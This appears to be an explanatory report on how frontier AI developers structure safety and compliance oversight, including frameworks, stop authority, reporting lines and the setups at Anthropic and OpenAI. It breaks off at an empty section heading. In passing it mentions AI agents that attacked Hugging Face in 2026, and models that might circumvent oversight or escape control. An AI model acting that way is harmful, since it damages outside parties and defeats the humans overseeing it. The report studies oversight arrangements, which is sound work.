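# Central safety and compliance functions within and across AI developers

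## What a central safety or compliance function is

A central safety or compliance function is a unit or officer inside an AI developer whose one clear responsibility is to ensure that the company builds and releases its models within its own safety rules and the law. Banks and airlines have long had comparable units. The idea is new among AI developers, and those that have adopted parts of it have done so in quite different ways.

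These companies are frontier developers, meaning those that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. Lawmakers define the category more precisely, by the amount of computing used in training. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on catastrophic risks from AI, covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the law's stricter duties apply to developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations.

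### From a training run to a release

Developers start work on a new model by planning its size, the data it will learn from and how much computing it will use. They then carry out the training run, a computation that can last for months and gradually sets the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Engineers fine-tune the result on narrower material, add safeguards such as filters on its inputs and outputs, and test it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) groups designing, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards under "development", and uses "deployment" for releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks.

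AI companies deploy models to different degrees. A company's own staff are often the first users, and they use a new model for coding and research before any customer has access. The company may then sell access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers, or it may publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot take them back.

Someone has to judge safety at several points along this path, starting before training. A company whose finished model would be dangerous if stolen must decide whether its security is good enough to protect it. During training, evaluators test unfinished versions, and someone must decide whether the results allow training to continue. Internal use needs a separate decision, because a model with access to tools and networks can do damage from inside the company. After the July 2026 incident in which its agents attacked Hugging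 Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet. A developer must also decide whether to release the model, which is the decision the public sees. After release, it must watch for misuse and accidents and decide whether what it finds calls for a repair, a withdrawal or a report to the authorities.

Many developers have published a frontier safety framework, a set of rules for making these judgements that links model capabilities to required safeguards. If tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous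 capabilities, introduced the concept in 2023. Its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found twelve developers with such a document. Nine of the twelve gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's framework, for example, has two levels of danger that require safeguards at different stages. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches the Critical level if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI had not classified any model as Critical until 1 September 2026, when *Path to Astra* (2026)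 placed the model Astra at that level for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems. OpenAI had earlier said only that Astra might reach the level, but changed its view after further tests.

Words such as "meaningful" and "sufficiently" leave much to the judgment of whoever reads the test results, and the frameworks are often vague about who that is. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. A recurring weakness was that the frameworks did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores measure what companies had put in writing by late 2025, and a company may well do more or less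 than it writes down.

### Safety and compliance

An AI developer's safety function is the staff responsible for assessing and reducing the danger its models pose to others. Its compliance function is the staff responsible for making sure the company follows the law and its own published rules. These are different jobs, but they share a lot of work, and in a small company the same few people may do both.

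Suppose this developer is a large one that operates only in the United States, and its testers find that its new model is alarmingly good at persuading people to do things like hand over their savings or give up medical treatment. SB 53 requires the company to assess and manage risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from autonomous cyberattacks, from AI systems that commit serious crimes on their own, and from systems that escape their developers' or users' control. It doesn't list manipulation, although the EU's Code of Practice, a set of detailed commitments under the AI Act, does. Most frameworks also omit it. In METR's comparison, only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA name manipulation among the threats they cover. So the company could probably release the model without breaking SB 53 or its own framework. A safety function doing its job would strongly object to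 the release, even though a compliance officer checking the list of duties would find nothing wrong.

Now suppose the company's next model is a modest one. Staff have used it internally for four months and correctly judged the risk of catastrophe to be negligible. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they have arranged another reasonable schedule. The company never sent one, so the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million even though the release harms no one. Excellent evaluators would not have prevented this violation, because the company's mistake was missing a reporting deadline.

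Reporting deadlines also differ between states. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Keeping track of such requirements takes different skills from assessing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

OpenAI covers safety and legal compliance in separate documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices match legal requirements in California and the EU. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The processes in the *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight. The Preparedness Framework's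 Critical level applies during development, regardless of release plans.

The safety and compliance functions overlap because SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework binding. A company that breaks its own framework faces the same penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so compliance staff also have to care about the safety rules it publishes. This gives safety staff an ally, but the two groups may disagree about how to word the framework. Safety staff will tend to want precise thresholds so that dangerous models are caught, while compliance staff have a reason to prefer "as appropriate" to avoid fines. Stelling and colleagues found wording of that kind in most frameworks, even for steps as serious as pausing development. They allow that technical uncertainty may make it a pragmatic choice, and their study does not show that lawyers put it there. Still, the incentive is one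 reason to ask who in the company writes the framework as well as who applies it.

### Three meanings of "central"

People who call for a "central" function may want a company to put its experts in one unit, make one person accountable, or give one part of the company the power to decide. A company can do any one of these without the other two.

A developer could gather all its evaluators in one department and have them send each report to whichever executive owns the model. The expertise would be central, but each product head would decide alone and no one would be responsible for safety across the company. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework also separated expertise from decision-making, though less sharply. In the passage that *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes, a dedicated team tests the limits of frontier models and writes reports, and this work is meant to "inform" decisions.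 By 2025, OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group that evaluated models and, according to the comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), reported to the company's leadership and a board committee.

An accountable officer is one named executive who answers for the whole safety or compliance function. In a 2025 legislative proposal, Anthropic suggested requiring developers to identify a "primarily responsible corporate officer" for carrying out and complying with their frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, describes a hypothetical developer, Unicorn, whose Chief Safety Officer is accountable for the framework and is the regulator's single point of contact. A company could appoint such an officer and still leave its evaluators spread across product teams and every release decision with the chief executive. Few frameworks describe such a post. Stelling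 and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% and three other developers 25% on the criterion of a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median score was zero.

A developer can also centralize the power to decide without centralizing expertise. For example, one committee might vote on every release but rely on testers who work for separate product teams. If a release goes wrong, each committee member can blame the others. Google DeepMind's published arrangements seem to concentrate power less than such a committee would. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the response plan goes for approval to "appropriate" bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council.

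Accountability, expertise and decisions can each be centralised, but the arguments for centralising do not support all three equally. Schuett (2022) warns in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that splitting responsibility between executives dilutes it, and that a risk can go unmanaged because two teams each assume the other is handling it. Both points favour making one person accountable, but they do not show that the experts should be in one central team, and Schuett wants the people closest to a risk to keep managing it. Centralising decisions needs a separate argument, which is that an officer who answers for releases but cannot delay one is badly placed to do the job. Such an officer lacks stop authority, the power to halt or delay a training run, an internal use or a release.

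### The three lines model

The three lines model, a standard approach in finance and many other industries, divides risk management among the teams that create a risk, the staff who oversee them, and the internal auditors who check both. The first line builds the product and manages its risks from day to day. In an AI company, this includes a research lead who fine-tunes a model on curated data to make it less harmful. The second line advises, monitors and challenges the first. For example, a risk specialist might draft the testing policy and later dispute an inadequate evaluation. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management, tests whether controls work, and reports to the board. An internal auditor might look for ways researchers could avoid a mandatory impact assessment and tell the board about any they find.

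Safety and compliance functions mostly belong among the overseers, but this depends on their authority. Schuett puts a legal and compliance team in the second line if it only supports the builders and has no decision-making power, and in the first if it is responsible for ensuring compliance. By the same reasoning, a safety function that gains stop authority shares in the decisions as well as advising and criticising, so someone else has to check its judgement. The need for that check is a reason to have internal audit as well, rather than to withhold the authority.

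In Schuett's version of the model, the executive in charge of product development or research is ultimately responsible for risks from AI, while a chief risk officer is the single point of accountability for the risk management process. Appointing a chief risk officer therefore does not relieve the head of research of blame for a dangerous AI model.

The model is popular, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He cites a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% said their organisation followed it, although the survey left out respondents who had never heard of it. Critics say that builders are rewarded for profit rather than caution, that overseers are too close to the profit-makers and often lack the skill to challenge them, and that with several layers of checking, everyone can come to believe somebody else is in charge. Overseers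 may also fail to notice that they see only what the builders choose to show them. Schuett thinks these faults can be fixed. The last one seems especially hard to fix in a frontier developer, because the people who best understand a new AI model are usually those who just built it.

### One function in each developer, or one across them

The subject raises two linked questions. The first is whether each frontier developer should have one central safety or compliance function. The second is whether there should be one across developers, in the form of a cross-developer body, which is a single organisation that sets or checks safety rules for several competitors. A strong function inside one company can delay that company's model while a rival releases its own, which is an argument for common rules. Common rules also need people inside each company with the authority to apply them.

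Events in 2026 gave the first question some urgency. Astra's capabilities and the attack on Hugging Face showed that dangers could arise well before release. The European Commission was also due to begin enforcing the AI Act's duties for the most capable models in August. On 29 September Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: technical and operational controls, an internal team that checks that they work and ensures faults are fixed, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The layers don't include a single named executive, so a company could apparently honour the accord with a central team and no accountable officer. In November the Australian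 government announced it would legislate for compulsory safety frameworks and a new regulator, though Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there was no draft bill.

Discussion of a shared body across developers moved just as quickly. At the start of September, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were arguing that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could avert a competitive "race to the bottom", according to Borak's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with both companies on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies in the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. In November,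 ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined six governments in a declaration that commits them to common technical standards. Google and Meta had not signed it, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce it.

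## Where the function sits and whom it answers to

A developer setting up a safety or compliance function has to decide what it is for, whom its head reports to, what budget and staff it gets, what it may look at, how the company pays its staff and who can dismiss them. Few AI companies have published answers to all of these questions. Regulators and prosecutors in the United States have faced the same questions in other businesses, and their guidance is a reasonable place to start, although they wrote it more for fraud and bribery than for dangerous models.

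### What the function needs

The mandate is the written statement of what the function must do and which decisions it takes part in. Without one, a product manager can leave the safety staff out of a launch meeting without breaking any rule. A vague mandate is only slightly better. In *Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?*, Serine (2026) says risk and compliance staff should turn principles into thresholds, triggers and rules about what evidence to keep. The advice is for companies that use AI, but a company that trains it could follow it too. Its mandate might say that the function must receive the results of every dangerous-capability test before training continues, before staff use the model and before release.

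The reporting line determines who can tell the function to drop a matter. If the head of safety works for the head of product, the person with the most to lose from a delay also sets safety's priorities. Long reporting lines can also keep bad news from senior management. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), the proposal on which Stelling and colleagues based their scoring, warns that managers at every level have an incentive to pass good news upwards, so senior management may receive only a small fraction of what it needs to know about risk. For example, a test report that the model found a way around the filter in an afternoon can be softened to "some residual concerns" by the time it reaches the chief executive.

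The best-known American guidance on budget and staff is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024). Good, Dunn and Wykowska (2024), in *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, explain that prosecutors use it to judge the compliance programme of a company facing criminal enforcement. It tells them to ask whether the programme is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively". According to KPMG's *Corporate Compliance* (2024), the latest version also compares the resources and technology of compliance and risk staff with those of the rest of the company. At a frontier developer, that comparison should include computing time. Even twenty evaluators can run only short tests if they have little of it, and a model may show its most dangerous abilities only in long ones.

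Someone also has to notice when the budget is too small. In voluntary 2023 guidance for healthcare companies, quoted in Compliance Today (2024), the inspector general of the US health department asks the board to review regularly whether the compliance officer has enough staff and resources for the company's size and complexity. A developer whose models grow more capable every few months would need such reviews more often than a hospital does.

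Companies can easily promise evaluators access to information, but it is hard to define what that access should include. An evaluator who receives only the finished model, with its filters switched on, can measure how well the filters work but learns little about what happens when someone gets past them. She also needs unfinished versions, a version without safeguards, and records of how the company's own staff use the model, because without them even excellent tests may miss the danger.

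Pay can undermine evaluators' independence. If their bonuses depend on launch dates or revenue, each delay they recommend costs them money, and owning shares in the company has much the same effect. JD Supra's *DOJ Updates Its Corporate Compliance Programs Guidance* lists pay structures among the elements that prosecutors examine. The pay of the people who build the products matters too, but it is hard to get right. Cutting a product head's bonus after a safety incident would encourage care, but it would also discourage the product head from reporting incidents.

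Protection from dismissal matters most for the head of the function. Some frameworks protect ordinary staff who report a breach. Stelling and colleagues gave four of the twelve developers scores of at least 75% for commitments on speaking up, which included anonymous reporting channels and promises not to retaliate. These commitments would do little for a head of safety who had reported no breach but was more cautious than the chief executive liked. The chief executive could replace her, citing poor judgement, without breaking any of them. Requiring the board's consent before anyone dismisses her or cuts her pay would help, though a determined chief executive could still eliminate her job in a reorganisation.

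### Schuett's three lines in an AI company

Schuett's proposal is the most detailed attempt to assign these jobs to actual teams. It is meant for medium-sized research laboratories (he included OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and big technology companies such as Microsoft and Meta.

His first line starts with the research lead on a single project in a laboratory, or the manager of a single AI product in a big technology company. Where AI is only one component of a product, it starts with the person who leads work on that component. Above them are managers of wider areas, such as reinforcement learning, and at the top is an executive such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. These people estimate how likely and how serious the risks are, put safeguards in place, protect the model from theft and tell the board how much risk remains.

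The second line consists mainly of the risk management team and the legal and compliance team. Schuett found that risk teams at big technology companies focused mostly on dangers to the company itself, such as lawsuits and bad publicity. He would widen their job to include harm to society. He advises against creating a separate team for AI risk because it could blur responsibility again. Most laboratories had no risk team and would have to form one or give the work to other staff.

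Schuett is wary of using technical safety, ethics or policy teams as the second line because they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) otherwise follows his scheme but allows technical safety and security teams in that role. The profile seems right on this point. A second line has to challenge the builders, and at a frontier developer the technical safety staff may be the only people outside the project who can tell a good test from a bad one. Schuett himself suggests workshops to make such teams aware of wider responsibilities, and teaching a safety researcher that risk management is part of her job is surely easier than teaching a risk manager to evaluate a frontier model.

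For the third line, internal audit, he says big technology companies should add people who cover AI's risks to society, which their existing auditors tend to neglect. Laboratories usually have no internal auditors, so he says they need to appoint some. An ethics board could share the work if it were independent of management.

Schuett expects this arrangement to close several kinds of gap. Some risks have no owner because they are too diffuse to belong to any one project, and clear assignments help with these. Other risks have an owner who lacks the expertise, information or time to deal with them, and specialist support can help. Some controls fail in practice, perhaps because the company relied on a single list of known risks or did not consider that someone might deliberately evade them. Auditors should find some of these failures. The last gap is that part-time directors depend on the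 executives they oversee for most of their information.

He admits that much of this rests on plausibility. He thinks gaps in responsibility probably contributed to some of the incidents rated moderate or severe in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, but he knows of no public data that would show whether they did. Even good evidence from banks might not apply to AI companies, which are more focused on research and whose technology creates a broader range of risks. He also expects the results to depend heavily on how a company implements the model and on whether the people involved are able and willing to look for faults.

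Extra layers take time and money, and some of their work will overlap. Schuett accepts this when the danger is catastrophic, because he would rather have two teams cover the same risk than none.

### One late finding under four arrangements

A company can give these jobs to a single safety officer, a committee of executives, a central risk unit, or specialists placed in its product and research teams. The differences between these arrangements are clearest when a problem arises at a bad time.

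Suppose that ten days before a launch, an evaluator gives the new model a day to attack a replica of a hospital's computer network. In earlier one-hour tests it never got in, but this time it gets in on 6 of 20 attempts. The company's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can do this "reliably", and they would take five weeks to build. The sales team has already promised customers the model.

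With a single officer in charge, the evaluator knows whom to call. The officer can read the result that evening, and nobody doubts that she has to respond. She then has to decide whether 6 in 20 counts as "reliably". If she has no staff, she'll probably ask the people who built the model, who might object that a real hospital would have noticed the attack and cut it off. She may have no way to tell whether that objection is sound.

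If a committee of the heads of research, product, security and legal affairs makes the decision instead, it can arrange in one meeting what the officer would have to ask others for, because its members together control the launch date and the engineers who could build the safeguards. But the heads of research and product both want the launch, and a committee can usually find a compromise. It might release the model on time, watch customers closely and add the safeguards later. This could be the right decision, but the members might also choose it mainly to stay on good terms.

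Much depends on who sits on the risk committee. Stelling and colleagues credited only one of the twelve developers, G42 in the United Arab Emirates, with a dedicated risk committee of managers. Its members are two executives for responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel, none of whom runs a product.

A central unit would handle the technical question best. The evaluator's colleagues could repeat the test the next morning with the hospital's monitoring switched on, then look up how they had treated the previous model. By the end of the week they could have a report that the builders would find hard to dismiss, but the unit would still have to give it to somebody with the power to act on it. The unit may also be partly why the discovery came so late, if the builders sent it the model only two weeks before launch. Stelling and colleagues found no developer whose framework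 described a central function coordinating all its risk work. NVIDIA came closest, scoring 50% for teams with the authority and expertise to intervene.

An evaluator placed in the product team might never have faced this emergency. She would have worked with unfinished versions for months, and might have heard an engineer mention how far the model got when he left it running overnight. With two months' notice, the team could have had the safeguards ready for launch day. But if she makes the discovery with ten days left, her manager is the person running the launch. Even if he doesn't order her to keep quiet, she can easily persuade herself to do a few more runs before telling anyone, which takes a week. Meanwhile, a specialist in another product team may have decided that "reliably" means 15 times in 20.

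These arrangements have different weaknesses, so combining them could offset some of those weaknesses. Evaluators could sit beside the engineers but belong to a central unit that sets their pay and defines "reliably" for them. The officer would lead the unit, and the committee would meet to change dates and reassign people once it had her assessment. This would cost more than any one arrangement, and a small developer might manage only an officer and a few evaluators. Starting early helps under any arrangement. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers do most of their risk work while planning a model, before the final training run, partly because a release deadline creates pressure to compromise.

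### The case for centralising and the case against

The hospital example shows why people want a common standard. When every team interprets "reliably" for itself, the most impatient team will tend to choose the loosest reading, and the others will ask why they should be stricter. A central unit can define the term once and apply that definition to every model.

A central unit can also take in problems that no other team is responsible for. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Creating a central unit does not make anyone look for such risks, but an engineer who notices something strange that fits none of the company's categories would at least know where to send it.

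The argument for making one person accountable is mostly about how people behave when they know they will be held responsible. A committee member who has doubts about a launch can tell herself that the head of security would have spoken up if it were dangerous. A single officer can't rely on someone else to object, so she has a strong personal reason to ask for the extra test. Everyone else also knows whose questions they have to answer.

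Critics of centralising worry first that central staff may learn about a model from reports, while the engineers learn about it by using it every day. Placing evaluators in the engineering teams solves much of this problem, but they may come to share the team's enthusiasm for the launch. Moving them to a different team every year or so would limit that risk, although the team they left would lose their knowledge of the model.

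A related worry is that engineers will treat safety as the safety department's job. People who expect a specialist to catch every mistake may well become less careful. On paper, Schuett's scheme addresses this by leaving the research lead responsible for the risks of her own project, however many people check her work. Whether that changes how engineers behave depends on habits and incentives that an organisation chart doesn't determine. Most frameworks hardly mention these. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for building awareness of risk into daily work.

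Centralising also makes the function easier to capture. If all safety judgements pass through one office, a chief executive who wants fewer objections has only one person to win over or replace. Defenders can correctly reply that scattered specialists are even easier to overrule, because a manager can deal with each of them separately without anyone outside the team hearing of it, whereas the removal of a chief safety officer is hard to hide. But visibility helps only if someone with power is watching and cares. That requires an independent board and auditors who talk to it, and a company without them has good reason to fear putting all safety judgements in one office.

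The remaining objection, on grounds of both fairness and safety, is that a company might appoint an officer, let the chief executive ignore her advice and then blame her when a release goes badly. Sensible candidates would refuse the job, leaving it to people who don't mind being ignored. One reply is to give her authority over the release. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* instead proposes a chief risk officer who is accountable for the process of managing risk but makes no risk decisions, on the grounds that the people who advise on a decision should be different from those who make it.

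Both positions can work if officers are held accountable for what they have the power to decide. An officer who can block a release should answer for the releases she allows. If she only advises, the chief executive should answer for the release and she should answer for the quality of her advice. Problems arise when a company does not make clear which kind of officer it has. Anthropic's framework tasked its Responsible Scaling Officer with approving training and deployment decisions, yet Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post was meant to make decisions or challenge them.

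### The general counsel, the chief executive or the board

Many companies put compliance under the general counsel, their chief lawyer. This is a natural choice, since compliance requires knowing the law. Communications with a lawyer may also be legally privileged, which can keep them out of court, so staff may be more willing to write down what went wrong.

The US health inspector general strongly disagrees with this choice. Arnold & Porter's *OIG Publishes General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023) summarises the guidance as saying that a compliance officer should report directly to the chief executive or the board, and should not lead or report to the legal or finance departments or give legal or financial advice. Kusserow (2023), in *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel*, reports that legal counsel oversees the compliance officer in 15% of organisations and argues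 that combining the two roles creates conflicts of interest. A general counsel has to defend the company, which often means saying little about a problem that a compliance officer has to raise.

This guidance is for healthcare, and other authorities are less strict. NAVEX's *From Healthcare Sector a Big Push for CCO Autonomy* notes that the Justice Department's guidance doesn't expressly require companies to separate compliance from the general counsel, although the department does tell prosecutors to consider how much autonomy the compliance function has.

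An AI developer's safety and compliance functions could report to different people. A general counsel's office can track reporting deadlines in California and New York well, and a small company may have nobody else to do it. Safety is a poor fit there. For example, the persuasive model could talk people out of their savings without its developer breaking SB 53 or its own framework. A lawyer asked about that release would be right to say that it was probably allowed, but the head of safety needs a boss who will ask whether the company should go ahead.

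The chief executive has the power to act on the function's findings. Ten days before a launch, only she can overrule the head of product in an afternoon. She is also likely to be the person who promised investors the launch. The board has more distance from such promises, but it meets a few times a year and knows mostly what executives tell it. It would be a slow and badly informed manager of a function that has to make judgements every day.

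Schuett therefore has the chief risk officer report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* separates the reporting lines more sharply. The head of research reports to the chief executive, the chief risk officer to the board or its risk committee, and internal audit to the board or its audit committee, so bad news can reach the board by more than one route.

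Two reporting lines seem better than one for the head of safety. She would work with the chief executive day to day and could go to the board without asking permission. She should also meet the directors alone at fixed times. If she sees them only when she asks to, asking for a meeting amounts to accusing the chief executive, and she will put it off.

### Safety research and safety approval

Under the health inspector general's guidance, as quoted in Corporate Compliance Insights' *OIG Compliance Program Guidance*, the compliance officer should also be independent of other duties that might impair her ability to raise risks. At a frontier AI developer, the most tempting extra duty is research. The people who know most about whether a model is safe are often those working to make it safer, and it seems wasteful not to let them approve releases as well.

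There are good reasons to keep the two jobs apart. A researcher who has spent a year on a safeguard is badly placed to judge whether it works. She may also depend on the head of research for computing time, which would make it harder for her to refuse his model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* separates advisers from decision-makers to avoid conflicts of interest. That separation concerns senior managers and risk officers, but the reasoning applies at least as well to someone assessing her own work.

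Completely separating approval from research would also cause problems. Approvers who do no research would soon fall behind and have to trust summaries written by the people they are supposed to check. Researchers would no longer see how models fail just before release, and seeing those failures is one of the better ways to learn what to work on next.

A developer could avoid most of this by separating the jobs for each safeguard rather than by department. Researchers would give evidence on any model and could help judge most of them, but nobody would approve a release that depended on their own work. For each safeguard, a team other than the one that built it would try to break it. In the hospital case, the engineers building the missing protections are the best people to ask whether five weeks is realistic, but someone else should decide whether the protections work.

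## How leading AI developers arrange it

Anthropic has at times made the same person responsible for research and approval. Its safety rules depend on a Responsible Scaling Officer, and according to AI Productivity, co-founder Jared Kaplan took over that post in 2024 while chief science officer. He replaced Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was chief technology officer. Both men knew the models well but helped lead the work they had to approve. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI divide the jobs differently.

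### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, handles reports of possible breaches and interprets the policy. The post combines much of a safety function's authority with a good deal of a compliance function's work.

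Anthropic sets out its main judgements in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Its specialists assess the dangers and write a draft. Other staff look for gaps and weak methods, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release plans can go ahead. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

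Passing on the criticism is a sensible precaution, because people tend to soften bad news as they report it up a company. If a tester thought an evaluation was too short, the directors have a fair chance of finding out, though perhaps only after the model's release. Anthropic doesn't produce a Risk Report for each new model, so it could release a model in September and send the directors its full assessment in November. It promises to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the policy doesn't require the directors to see that analysis first.

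The directors are usually told of the decision and don't vote on it, but they must vote when Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with its rivals. Suppose its next model could help a well-funded team build a biological weapon, and the main argument for releasing it is that a competitor's model already gives the same help. The chief executive and the officer would need explicit approval for that report from both the board and the Trust. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the reports also let Anthropic signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

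This does limit the two executives, but the board and the Trust must approve the decision only if the comparison plays a "major role" in it. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about interpreting the policy, so it may be the officer who decides whether the directors get a vote. An officer who wanted to avoid a vote could present the comparison as a minor point.

Anthropic also relies on its staff to notice problems. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, and everyone with regular clearance receives a version with minimal cuts. Until July 2026, Anthropic had promised the complete version to all staff with regular clearance. It said it changed this because some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Employees can report a possible breach anonymously, and at least one executive who can receive these reports must not work under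 the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those that turned out to be wrong.

Anthropic found several lapses when it reviewed its first year under the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months, because the shorter one had led to rushed work. That may well have been the right change, but a company that relaxes a rule after finding it has broken it needs someone else to agree. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

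### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI separates advisers from decision-makers more clearly. It set up an internal Safety Advisory Group in the first version of its framework (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps the group, which judges whether safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. Management then makes the final decision, according to The Decoder.

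Saachi Jain is the executive who runs safety at OpenAI day to day. In August 2026, a company spokesperson described her as "our head of safety" and said that the leaders of its work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to her. She works directly under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, who is responsible for both.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of directors, sits above management. OpenAI formed it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). The chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of its four original members, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman left the committee that September. Zico Kolter now chairs it.

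The committee's position became more complicated in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, would control it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) followed more than a year of investigation and negotiation, in which the state obtained concessions on safety. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had promised to put safety and security before financial considerations in decisions about safety and security. Kolter would sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he could attend all the company's board meetings as an observer and see the information its board received about AI safety decisions. He said the committee would keep its existing authority.

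Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation confirms that he joined its board and the committee, but describes him as only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Its announcement presents the appointment as building on the October 2025 structure and mentions no new powers for the committee, so the committee's job apparently did not change.

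Paul Christiano's independence is fairly unusual for a director. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports his view that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on a path to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. To manage the conflict of interest, he will take no part there in model evaluations or in anything related to OpenAI.

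Jordan News describes the committee as having final authority over releases. If that is right, Kolter and Christiano have more power on the committee than they would with two votes on the company's board, where other directors could outvote them. But the committee can use this authority only if it learns of a problem in time, and most of its information must come from people who work for management.

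OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safety reviews at each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI tries to contain the model in an isolated environment. Before and during internal use, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. When it releases the model to customers, it adds protections against misuse. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, which leaves someone else to decide which ones are serious enough for the group to see. The board's committee oversees the process.

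In August, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was also replacing its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to put this into practice. Such a rule would regularly involve safety staff in decisions made months before release, provided that someone is responsible for rejecting weak documents.

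In December 2025, OpenAI also planned an outside advisory group, the Frontier Risk Council, to bring experienced cyber defenders into close contact with its teams, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. The council had no reported say over releases.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

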